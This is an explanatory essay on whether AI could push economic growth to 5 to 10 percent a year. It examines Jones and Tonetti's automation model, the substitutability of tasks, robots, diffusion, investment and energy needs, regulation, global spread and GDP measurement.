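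TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' edge

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus anything that raises or lowers productivity across the whole economy. The machines' edge is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Official statistics don't measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far firms had automated each one. On average, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 4.2 percent in the computer industry and 1.6 percent in retail.

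The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines. Walking and handling objects are difficult for machines but come naturally to people after millions of years of evolution.

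For private business, the result is

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

so machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and nearly all TFP growth came from that edge. It may seem strange that people hardly improved. But the data already leave out the gains from schooling, and a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than a graduate in 1950.

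Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace since 1950 but never taken over another task. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth. By 2023, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

Baumol's cost disease explains why. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. In reality capital's share was 42 percent in 2023, because machines kept taking over new tasks. New ideas made the machines better, but most of the value of those ideas came from letting machines do more tasks. By the same logic, AI that found a thousand ways to improve software could add less to growth than one that found a way to automate plumbing.

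The 87 percent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate were half as high, the machines' minimum edge would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much. With the original rate but σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by 57 percent.

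Jones and Tonetti's main result has also changed. In January 2026 they found that a freeze would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

### When machines help to invent better machines

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research takes a fixed share of GDP and produces ideas, which get harder to find roughly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. The ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Machines then take over more tasks in both research and production. Output rises, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel. Slow tasks limit the loop by holding back research as well as production.

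In one set of simulations, AI continues past patterns, and machines keep the edge of 3.6 percentage points a year that they have had in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their edge was 9.5 points a year.

If past patterns continue, growth in the March 2026 version reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, according to the introduction, though the chart seems to show it reaching that rate around 2060. Income per person in 2060 is then 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines instead improve everywhere as they have in computing, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

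The numbers differ between versions. The May figures come from slides for a talk by Jones, and the dates for growth rates are approximate, read from charts.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: growth in 2040, 2060 and 2080 | 1.8%, 2.4%, 3.1% | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
| Past patterns: income in 2060 compared with steady growth | +19% | +13% | +15% |
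| Computing everywhere: growth in 2030 and 2040 | not included | 6.1%, 9.6% | 7.3%, 13.0% |

The January simulations started from 1.4 percent growth instead of 2 percent and set σ at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3 in March. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses a later version with the same 13 percent growth in 2040, gives σ as 0.2. Despite these changes, growth in the slow case still stays below 5 percent through 2080.

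In the March version, the fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but actual US growth per person has stayed closer to 2 percent. If the same acceleration started in 2026, growth would pass 6 percent around 2036 and approach 10 percent around 2046. This acceleration would require machines to improve at nursing and building as fast as they have at making computers.

In the January version, Jones and Tonetti also tested what would happen if AI made research 25 percent more productive, on top of the automation already in the model. Output per person in 2040 would be 22 percent above the old trend instead of 4 percent. Growth would still be only 2.7 percent in 2040 and would reach about 5 percent around 2080.

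The paper considers three possible endings for each speed. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their tasks. In the baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow case, where past patterns continue, growth is almost identical under all three endings for the next 75 years, so whether some tasks always need people has little effect on growth this century.

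### Why the slow case heads for 19 percent

If output rises by 1 percent, research spending rises by 1 percent too, and the new ideas eventually raise output per person by a further Φ (phi) percent. Φ measures the strength of the flywheel, much like the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth. In the baseline, it is

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s_K/(1−s_K))

- **λ/(1−φ)** is the returns to research, here one-third.
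- **θ_L** is how much 1 percent more ideas improves people's productivity at their tasks, in percent. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5.
- **θ_K** is the same for machines, at 4.13 in the slow case and 9.96 in the fast one.
- **s_K** is capital's share of income, which settles at about 0.36. Dividing by 1−s_K accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy builds.

The slow case gives ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57), or about 0.95. The fast case gives 2.06. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth leads to a larger one and growth explodes. When it is below 1, growth settles at

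growth of output per person = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. Population growth of 1 percent raises output by 1 percent, the flywheel adds 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and so on. The rounds add up to 20 percent growth in total output, or 19 percent per person.

The full effect takes a very long time to build up because the rounds shrink slowly and weak links delay each one. Growth is still only about 3 percent in 2080. The long-run figure of 19 percent is also extremely sensitive to the assumptions. Long-run growth would be 9.5 percent if the population grew by 0.5 percent a year, and zero if the population stopped growing. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth would be between 5 and 10 percent only if Φ were between about 0.83 and 0.91.

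When Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes, but not necessarily this century. In the January version, Φ was 1.40, yet growth was still only about 3 percent in 2080. Weak links slow the process even when Φ is 2.06. Income becomes infinite after about 40 years in the full simulation, compared with 23 years in a rough formula that treats the whole economy as one growing quantity.

### Is σ really that low?

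Most evidence on σ comes from studies of how readily firms replace workers with capital when labour becomes more expensive. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that found an average elasticity of 0.3. Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. Firms replace workers partly by giving machines tasks that people used to do. σ measures how well one task substitutes for another when the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed, so it should be lower than these estimates.

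Even so, 0.3 is a judgement. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenarios, and Epoch AI uses about 0.6 in its GATE model. All the estimates are based on past equipment and ways of organising work, so they may be a poor guide to an economy where firms rebuild their products around AI.

Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for seeing how much this matters:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

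People improve by 0.5 percent a year and total output grows by 3 percent. The table shows Φ for three automation rates. The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

| σ | Half the estimated rate (0.85%) | Estimated rate (1.7%) | Computer industry (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

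Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in the model almost entirely to σ. In the table, the automation rate appears to matter at least as much. If the past rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the flywheel would be weak at every value of σ shown. Growth would eventually explode at all of those values if AI raised the rate to that of the computer industry.

### Could automation speed up?

Once capital's share of income is steady, output per person in the model grows at roughly the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate divided by 1−σ. This formula leaves out a small drag from other causes, which is assumed to fade in the simulations. With σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 3.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year for 5 percent growth, and 6.7 percent for 10 percent growth. The share of tasks left to people would then halve every 22 years at 5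 percent growth and every ten years at 10 percent, compared with about every 41 years at the past rate of automation.

For growth to reach 5 percent a year, the whole economy, including care homes and building sites, would have to automate as fast as the software industry did between 1987 and 2017, when machines took over 3.2 percent of its remaining tasks each year. Growth of 10 percent would require a much faster rate than even the computer industry's 4.2 percent a year.

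*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) gives several reasons why the past may be a poor guide to this rate. It responds to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, before they added the computing case.

One objection to the model is that it assumes ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors have more reason to work on a slow task as it takes up more spending. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar effect, in which machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks depend strongly on one another, companies put more capital into the tasks where machines have the least data. Machines then improve at those tasks too, automation keeps spreading, and capital's share of income rises despite Baumol's cost disease.

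That is a good reason to expect weak links to improve, but not necessarily faster than before. Inventors have always had this incentive, yet the automation rate in private business has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1950, slowing slightly after 2000. For the rate to rise, AI would have to make the hard tasks easier to automate, not just more rewarding.

Coey also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that improves AI directly. Better AI might also change the research process, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work. The slow case is very sensitive to such changes, since raising the returns to research from 0.33 to 0.35 would bring Φ to 1. Growth would still accelerate slowly at first, as in the January version.

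Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker is in effect a very capable machine. Treating AI this way would matter if digital workers multiplied or improved faster than past machines, especially at the tasks that people still do.

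People and machines also often share a task, but in the model one or the other does all of it. An electrician with an AI assistant might find a fault in half the time but still have to replace the wire. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year. If σ is 0.3 and automation continues at its past rate, raising that improvement to about 2.6 percent a year would bring growth to 5 percent. AI could therefore raise growth a lot by helping people with the slowest tasks, but the help would have to keep improving every year.

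### Robots

Cognitive AI on its own would leave most physical work to people. Jones and Tonetti think people will likely keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

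The argument is that AI systems began about a decade ago to apply what they learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Robot software can now learn general skills too, so further progress mostly requires more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement about robots explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. The slow case implies that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later.

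Jones replies that such changes take longer than the technology suggests. Self-driving cars did well in a 2005 race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, but the transition to them is still under way more than twenty years later. A robot that can complete a task in a demonstration may also still be too expensive to use. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine only when it costs less than a worker for the same result, so the firm would have to count the cost of repairs, supervision and mistakes.

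The rapid progress that Bayesian Investor cites is mainly in computer tasks, such as those in METR's tests. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that machines will improve as quickly at physical work. But a robot that could learn most manual jobs would break the historical pattern, because firms would no longer need a new machine for each task. Data from 1950 to 2023 can't rule out such a break, because no earlier machine had that ability.

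σ would still matter once human labour was no longer the weak link, although Bayesian Investor claims otherwise. Robots would need energy, materials and land, and σ would determine how much a shortage of one held back the rest. Conversable Economist adds that slow political and organisational change can also be a weak link. But energy supply, unlike the human population, can grow quickly if people build enough power stations, so replacing labour with robots could greatly raise the limit on growth.

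### Can customers do without the human tasks?

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do, such as tilling the soil, and count new methods as better ways of doing those tasks. This makes the past easier to measure, but it leaves out the possibility that a task disappears. Supermarkets, for example, let customers walk along the shelves rather than building machines to fetch goods from behind a counter.

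σ depends partly on how easily customers accept such changes. A bank can close its branches, for example, and a factory can deliver a house in finished sections. If the new version is much cheaper and customers find it nearly as good, the human task no longer holds back output.

People keep some work because their jobs include tasks that machines cannot do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the rest can become more valuable. Wages fall only when machines can do the whole job, as Jones expects for Uber drivers.

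In other cases the person is part of what customers pay for. Few people would watch robots play professional football just because they were better at it. As machines made other goods cheaper, people might spend more of their income on sport, live music and teaching, which improve slowly. Total output would then grow more slowly, even if factories and laboratories advanced rapidly.

New products can have the opposite effect by removing the need for human work without automating it. Jones and Tonetti explored a version of their model with new kinds of goods. They report that it gave many of the same predictions, but they chose the simpler version for the paper. Yet one of their examples of a lasting human task is helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and a drug that prevented dementia would eliminate that task.

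## Could adoption, investment and energy keep pace around the world?

The formula for a drug that prevents dementia adds nothing to economic output until companies manufacture the drug, doctors learn when to prescribe it, and somebody pays for it. Economists call the spread of a new technology among its users diffusion. Diffusion often follows an S-curve, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a report chapter from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Uptake is slow while most people wait to see how the first users fare, then speeds up, and slows again once only the reluctant remain.

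A fixed delay, like the wait for drug trials, postpones growth without lowering its long-run rate. In practice, some users adopt ideas faster than others. Suppose that each year firms close a tenth of the gap between the ideas that exist and the ideas they use. If growth in ideas rose immediately from 2 percent to 5 percent a year, output growth would pass 3 percent after about three years and 4 percent after about eight.

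Slow adoption reduces annual growth more when the gain is one-time. The 50 percent gain in the first section's example would add 4 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, but only 1.4 points if spread over thirty, too little to raise growth to 5 percent.

### How long electricity and computers took

Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), citing the economic historian Paul David, reports that around 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Productivity took even longer to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than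 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. A steam engine drove every machine in the building through heavy overhead shafts and belts, and scrapping this equipment while it still ran made no sense. Many owners instead added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The big gains came in the 1920s, when companies built new factories in which each machine had its own motor. The new factories could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines placed in the order of the work, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

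Electricity prices also fell substantially only after about 1914, once large central power stations and regional networks had replaced small generators in individual plants. This required political change too, because utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. Meanwhile, the end of mass immigration from Europe made industrial labour 50 to 70 percent more expensive relative to other prices. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer, which suited the new factories. David and Wright think the boom required both cheaper power and these changes in the labour market.

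Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing in the 1920s, which is encouraging. But TFP across the private economy rose by about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year, well short of the 3.3 percent that 5 percent growth would require.

Computers followed a similar course. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, describes an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs that starts with the personal computer's launch in 1981. For the first four years, investment in computing slightly reduced productivity growth. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth at about 0.6 percentage points a year. The national productivity boom took 15 years to arrive.

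Goldman estimates that every dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and reorganising work. Firms put off reorganising until the mid-1990s. The industries that spent most on redesigning their work eventually gained the most, rather than the earliest buyers of computers. If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, clear gains would appear around 2030 and peak around 2034. A peak gain of 0.6 percentage points would lift growth from 2 percent to only 2.6 percent.

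### How much do firms and workers use AI?

Surveys of AI use in the United States give very different answers, mostly because they count different things.

| Who uses AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | end of 2025 | 18% |
| Businesses | around December 2026 | 25% |
| Workers using generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
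| Employees using AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Employees using AI at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% |
| Employees using AI daily | August 2026 | 16% |

The 2025 figures come from a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The 25 percent figure is from the Census Bureau, cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The August 2026 figures are from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

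Allen attributes much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent to firm size. Most American firms are tiny (57 percent have fewer than five employees), but large firms employ most people and are more likely to use AI. Firm size can't be the whole explanation, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment and still gets only 32 percent. The wording of the questions, or who answers them, must also matter a good deal. The 78 percent comes from a survey of senior executives, who may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

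Most of this use is shallow. More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Among small businesses surveyed for The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it. Those owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most small business owners.

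This looks a lot like factories using electric motors to turn their old shafts. Still, AI may already be raising productivity. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar margin in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI was the cause, and industries already doing well may have been quicker to try it.

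### Could AI spread faster this time?

New technologies reach users sooner than they used to. WIPO estimates that the telegraph took almost 50 years on average to reach a country after its invention, the car about 36, and the mobile phone less than 20. People in virtually every country tried ChatGPT within days of its release. It ran on the phones, computers and internet connections they already had.

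AI use has spread more slowly at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did after its launch, while overall use, including at home, had grown faster than use of either the computer or the internet. Late in 2025, business use seemed to stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the share of Americans using AI at work at 11 percent, down a percentage point, but that estimate relied on an older Census question about AI in "producing goods and services", which missed uses such as office administration.

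By the Census Bureau's current, broader measure, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18 to 25 percent in about a year. If adoption continued at that pace along a standard S-curve, half would use AI by mid-2029 and 80 percent by late 2032. That is fast by historical standards, but the measure counts a firm that occasionally drafts emails with AI the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around it.

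AI may also make itself easier to adopt. It can explain new methods, write the software that connects old systems, and perhaps plan the reorganisation. An AI agent that could take over a whole job would require less reorganisation than a tool that speeds up a tenth of everyone's work.

Spending so far doesn't show firms reorganising any faster than they did for computers. Goldman finds that investment in AI hardware is growing faster than computing investment did at the same stage, but investment in reorganising work is growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending in 2026 on software, data, reorganisation and other intangibles. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, so firms are spending roughly 40 cents on intangibles for each extra dollar of hardware, compared with the $1.70 that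 computers eventually needed. The comparison is rough, and spending on intangibles came late with computers too.

The bigger problem with using ChatGPT's spread as a guide is that growth depends on how fast AI-generated ideas spread, and many of them won't be software. A better battery chemistry needs a new production line, and a new way to make cement needs new plants. Electric cars may be a closer comparison. WIPO finds that they have spread more slowly than other recent technologies because they depend on chargers and grid capacity.

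The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) predicts that AI will spread through the economy in a series of S-curves. Together these would speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only temporarily unless AI kept producing new ideas that started further S-curves.

### How much would a country have to invest?

If capital is to grow as fast as output, the share of output that a country has to invest is

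investment share = (capital ÷ yearly output) × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

If capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, a country growing at 2 percent must invest 3 × (2 + 5) = 21 percent of its output. The first row of the table gives the result for faster growth, and the other rows vary the assumptions.

| | 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
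| Capital worth 3 years of output, 5% wears out | 21% | 30% | 45% |
| Capital worth 2 years of output, 5% wears out | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Capital worth 3 years of output, 10% wears out | 36% | 45% | 60% |

These are growth rates of total output, so a growing population adds to the bill.

More productive capital lowers the investment required. If AI let the same factories, lorries and offices produce 50 percent more, capital would be worth two years of output instead of three, and growth of 10 percent would need no more investment than growth of 5 percent in the first row. Something like this happened in the 1920s, when capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 major industry groups. But AI also shifts investment towards chips, which raises the requirement because chips become obsolete much faster than buildings.

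China shows that a large country can invest on this scale, but also that investment alone isn't enough. It invested 40.5 percent of its GDP in 2024 and 46.6 percent at its peak in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*. By the formula in the first row, investing 40.5 percent of GDP should support growth of 8.5 percent. Official growth was 5 percent in 2025, according to the IMF (2026), and Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimates that the true figure was between 2.5 and 3 percent. When a country builds more than it has good uses for, its capital per unit of output rises, and it has to invest more to grow at the same rate.

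The AI boom is still small compared with the investment needed for faster growth. US hardware investment has risen by $697 billion since 2022, or 2.1 percent of GDP, whereas moving from 2 to 5 percent growth would require investing another 9 percent of GDP. Worldwide, companies' AI-related investment exceeds $1 trillion in 2026.

Households would have to spend a smaller share of their income for a time to fund the extra investment. Raising investment from 21 to 45 percent of output overnight would cut consumption by 30 percent. But if output grew by 10 percent a year instead of 2, consumption would be back above its old path in about five years. Higher interest rates could persuade some people to postpone spending, and a single country could also borrow abroad.

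Ideas could still speed up growth if people did not save more. Suppose investment stayed at 21 percent of output while TFP growth rose to the 3.3 percent a year that 5 percent growth requires. With capital earning a third of income, output growth would start at 4 percent and climb slowly towards 5, and output would end up about 16 percent lower than with the extra investment. A shortage of savings would therefore slow the rise in growth from ideas but not prevent it. It would be a much more serious problem for growth that comes from building ever more machines.

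That calculation assumes that new ideas work with existing equipment. Where they don't, firms have to wait until the equipment is worth replacing, as they did with steam-powered factories. Faster growth helps because more of the equipment is new. If investment keeps up as in the first row of the table, half of all capital is less than ten years old at 2 percent growth, less than seven at 5 percent and less than five at 10 percent.

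### Power, materials and robots

Power stations take time to build, even when there is money to pay for them. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an opinion column in the IMF's magazine, cites estimates that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030. Estevao warns that shortages of electricity and grid capacity could delay the spread of AI and keep inflation higher, even while other parts of the economy remain weak.

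The extra energy needed for faster growth depends on efficiency. If the economy used 2 percent less energy per unit of output each year, growth of 5 percent would require about 3 percent more energy a year. Supply would then have to double in 24 years, which looks manageable for most countries. At 10 percent growth, it would have to double in about nine years, and countries would have to build power stations and transmission lines at a pace that few rich ones have attempted recently.

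The physical limits on energy and land are a long way off. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If energy use and built-up land grew as fast as world output, with no gains in efficiency, growth of 5 percent a year would exhaust the land after about 86 years and the sunlight after about 140. At 10 percent, it would take about 44 and 72 years. People would object long before all the habitable land was built on, so the practical limit is nearer, but growth is unlikely to reach it in the next two decades.

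Minerals are a more immediate problem. If their use rose in line with output, 25 years of growth at 5 percent a year would consume as much as 49 years at today's rate. The equivalent would be 32 years at 2 percent growth and 103 years at 10 percent. A new mine can take more than a decade to open. In the meantime, high prices would encourage recycling and the use of cheaper substitutes, which AI might help to find.

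Builders have responded quickly to the demand for data centres. Goldman estimates that by late 2026 the kinds of construction involved employed 319,000 more people than the general trend since 2022 would suggest, up from its June estimate of 212,000. Some of these workers might otherwise have built homes or factories. Chip production has been growing much faster than 10 percent a year, so a chip shortage is more likely to delay the effects of AI than to hold growth down permanently.

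Robots matter because putting new ideas to use often takes physical work, and so does building the power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for a car-welding robot. If each robot at that price could do one person's work, 50 million would cost $5 trillion, or about 15 percent of one year's US GDP, which is affordable over a decade. Even if the industry made a million robots in its first year and raised production by 50 percent every year, it would take about eight years to make 50 million. But a welding robot can't do jobs such as rewiring a house, and nobody knows how much a robot that could do them would cost.

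China's economy grew by about 15 percent in its best years, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, so construction alone shouldn't rule out growth of 5 to 10 percent.

### Regulation and resistance

Governments could restrict the training of large models, stop developers from using copyrighted data, or require human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for long, because the gains from AI are so large and a country that restricted it would fear falling behind its rivals. They cite England, which from the 1780s banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had dropped the bans.

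That case is about keeping a technology from foreigners, which is different from a country declining to use it. Smuggling wouldn't help a hospital use an AI doctor that insurers refuse to cover. Erdil and Besiroglu contrast nuclear weapons, which spread despite efforts to control them, with nuclear power, which regulation held back. They expect AI to be more like the weapons. That seems plausible for laboratories and armies, but a new drug or power line needs a permit in a particular place, so nuclear power seems the better comparison for those.

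A rule that permanently reserves a task for people makes that task a weak link and can put a ceiling on output, whereas a rule that only delays approval postpones growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people keep a quarter of all tasks because nobody trusts AI to do them unsupervised, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is about a third. By their formula, machines that did unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output eightfold if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Growing at 5 percent a year instead of 2, the economy would use up that gain in about 70 years. At 10 percent, it would do so in about 27.

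Some regulation helps adoption. WIPO notes that safety inspections and drug approvals help new products spread by making people trust them more, and that common standards let equipment from different makers work together.

Workers can also slow AI adoption, even without a law. In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and 30 percent of those said they didn't want AI to take their job. In another survey, more than half of respondents had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. Companies that sell AI products or training commissioned these surveys, so the numbers may be unreliable. Still, people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help with the kind of reorganisation that made electricity and computers profitable.

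### What would it do for world growth?

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 10 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world growth would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3, or just under 5 percent. World growth would rise to 5.7 percent after ten years and 6.9 percent after twenty as the American share of output grew. If the United States grew by 5 percent and the rest by 3, world growth would start at 3.5 percent. The IMF weights the United States at about 15 percent in its world average because it adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. On that basis, even 10 percent growth in the United States would bring world growth to only about 4 percent.

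For the whole world to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year, other countries would have to use the new ideas too. Because ideas are nonrival, a company in Kenya can in principle use an American discovery without reinventing it. Ideas cross borders through patents, papers, imported machines, and multinational companies that train local staff. Competitors also learn by taking products apart.

Using a new idea can still be difficult. A farmer can spread a new fertiliser without knowing any chemistry, but a company that buys advanced robots needs people who can program and repair them. Many technologies also need changes to suit local conditions. A drought-resistant crop may do badly in a different soil, and a corner shop can't use a stock-control system built for supermarkets until someone makes a cheap version. WIPO calls the ability to use and adapt technology "absorptive capacity". It depends on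 schools, technical training and research institutions. Buying and running the equipment may also require affordable loans and reliable power.

Historically, rich countries have adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years before the world average, while African countries have mostly adopted them 10 to 50 years or more after the average. Poorer countries also used each technology less intensively once it arrived, and this gap in use widened for most of the past two centuries. It has narrowed for recent technologies such as 3G and 4G mobile networks and wind power.

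Generative AI spread across borders faster still. The United States accounted for more than 70 percent of worldwide traffic to the first services when they launched, and around 25 percent a month later. India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use it far more than their incomes would predict. In many of the poorest countries, limited internet access, a lack of skills and a shortage of data centres hold it back, and most systems work best in English. Europe also lags well behind the United States, so wealth isn't the only thing that matters. Bick and colleagues link this gap partly to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

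Estevao distinguishes countries that only use imported digital tools from those that can produce and export their own, such as China, India and South Korea. Producers attract steadier foreign investment, while the others depend more on money that can leave quickly. If AI stays within a few large technology companies and their suppliers, Estevao expects its returns to level off and the economy to become vulnerable once the investment boom peaks.

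Faster growth at the frontier would also widen the income gap caused by each year of delay in adopting new ideas. Suppose a country uses each new idea 20 years after the United States does and is otherwise identical. At 2 percent growth, Americans are 1.5 times as rich as its people. At 5 percent they would eventually be 2.7 times as rich, and at 10 percent 6.7 times. The follower would keep growing at the old rate for the first 20 years, and then its growth would speed up too. Cutting the delay to ten years would give it an extra decade's worth of progress, so the countries furthest behind would have the most to gain from adopting AI-generated ideas sooner.

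## Would GDP figures record the gains?

Even if firms adopt AI-generated ideas quickly, some of the benefits may never appear in GDP. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 company earnings calls and found no measurable effect of AI on national productivity so far, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). One of the researchers suggested that real gains may already exist but be missing from the statistics. If the missing gains were large enough, living standards could be rising by 5 percent a year while official growth stayed near 2 percent.

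### From spending to real output

To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending in current prices by a price index, which tracks the average change in prices. If spending on bread rises by 5 percent and its price by 3 percent, people are buying about 2 percent more bread. If the price actually rose by only 2 percent, they are buying about 3 percent more. Overstating inflation therefore understates real growth by about the same amount.

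The hard part is comparing prices when products change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to price exactly the same items every month, as Groshen, Moyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change*. When an item disappears for good, staff choose a replacement and adjust its price if the two differ too much. For a car, they may ask the manufacturer what a new feature costs. If the price rises by $500 and the feature accounts for $300, only the other $200 counts as inflation.

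For computers, statisticians use hedonic adjustment, which estimates how much buyers pay for characteristics such as speed and memory and uses this to compare old models with new ones. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compare it to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box. In the late 1990s the average price of a personal computer fell by about 8 percent a year, but the price of a computer of constant quality fell by about 33 percent a year.

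### A hundredfold increase that hardly shows

To calculate total growth, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. US statisticians have updated these weights every year since the mid-1990s, a method called chain-weighting.

Suppose an economy produces only computing and food. Over 20 years, the output of computing rises a hundredfold, or about 26 percent a year, while the output of food stays the same. Computing becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. The economy's measured growth then depends on which prices statisticians use.

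| Prices used to value output | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Prices in the first year | 5.95 |
| Prices in the last year | 1.01 |
| Prices updated every year | about 1.15 |

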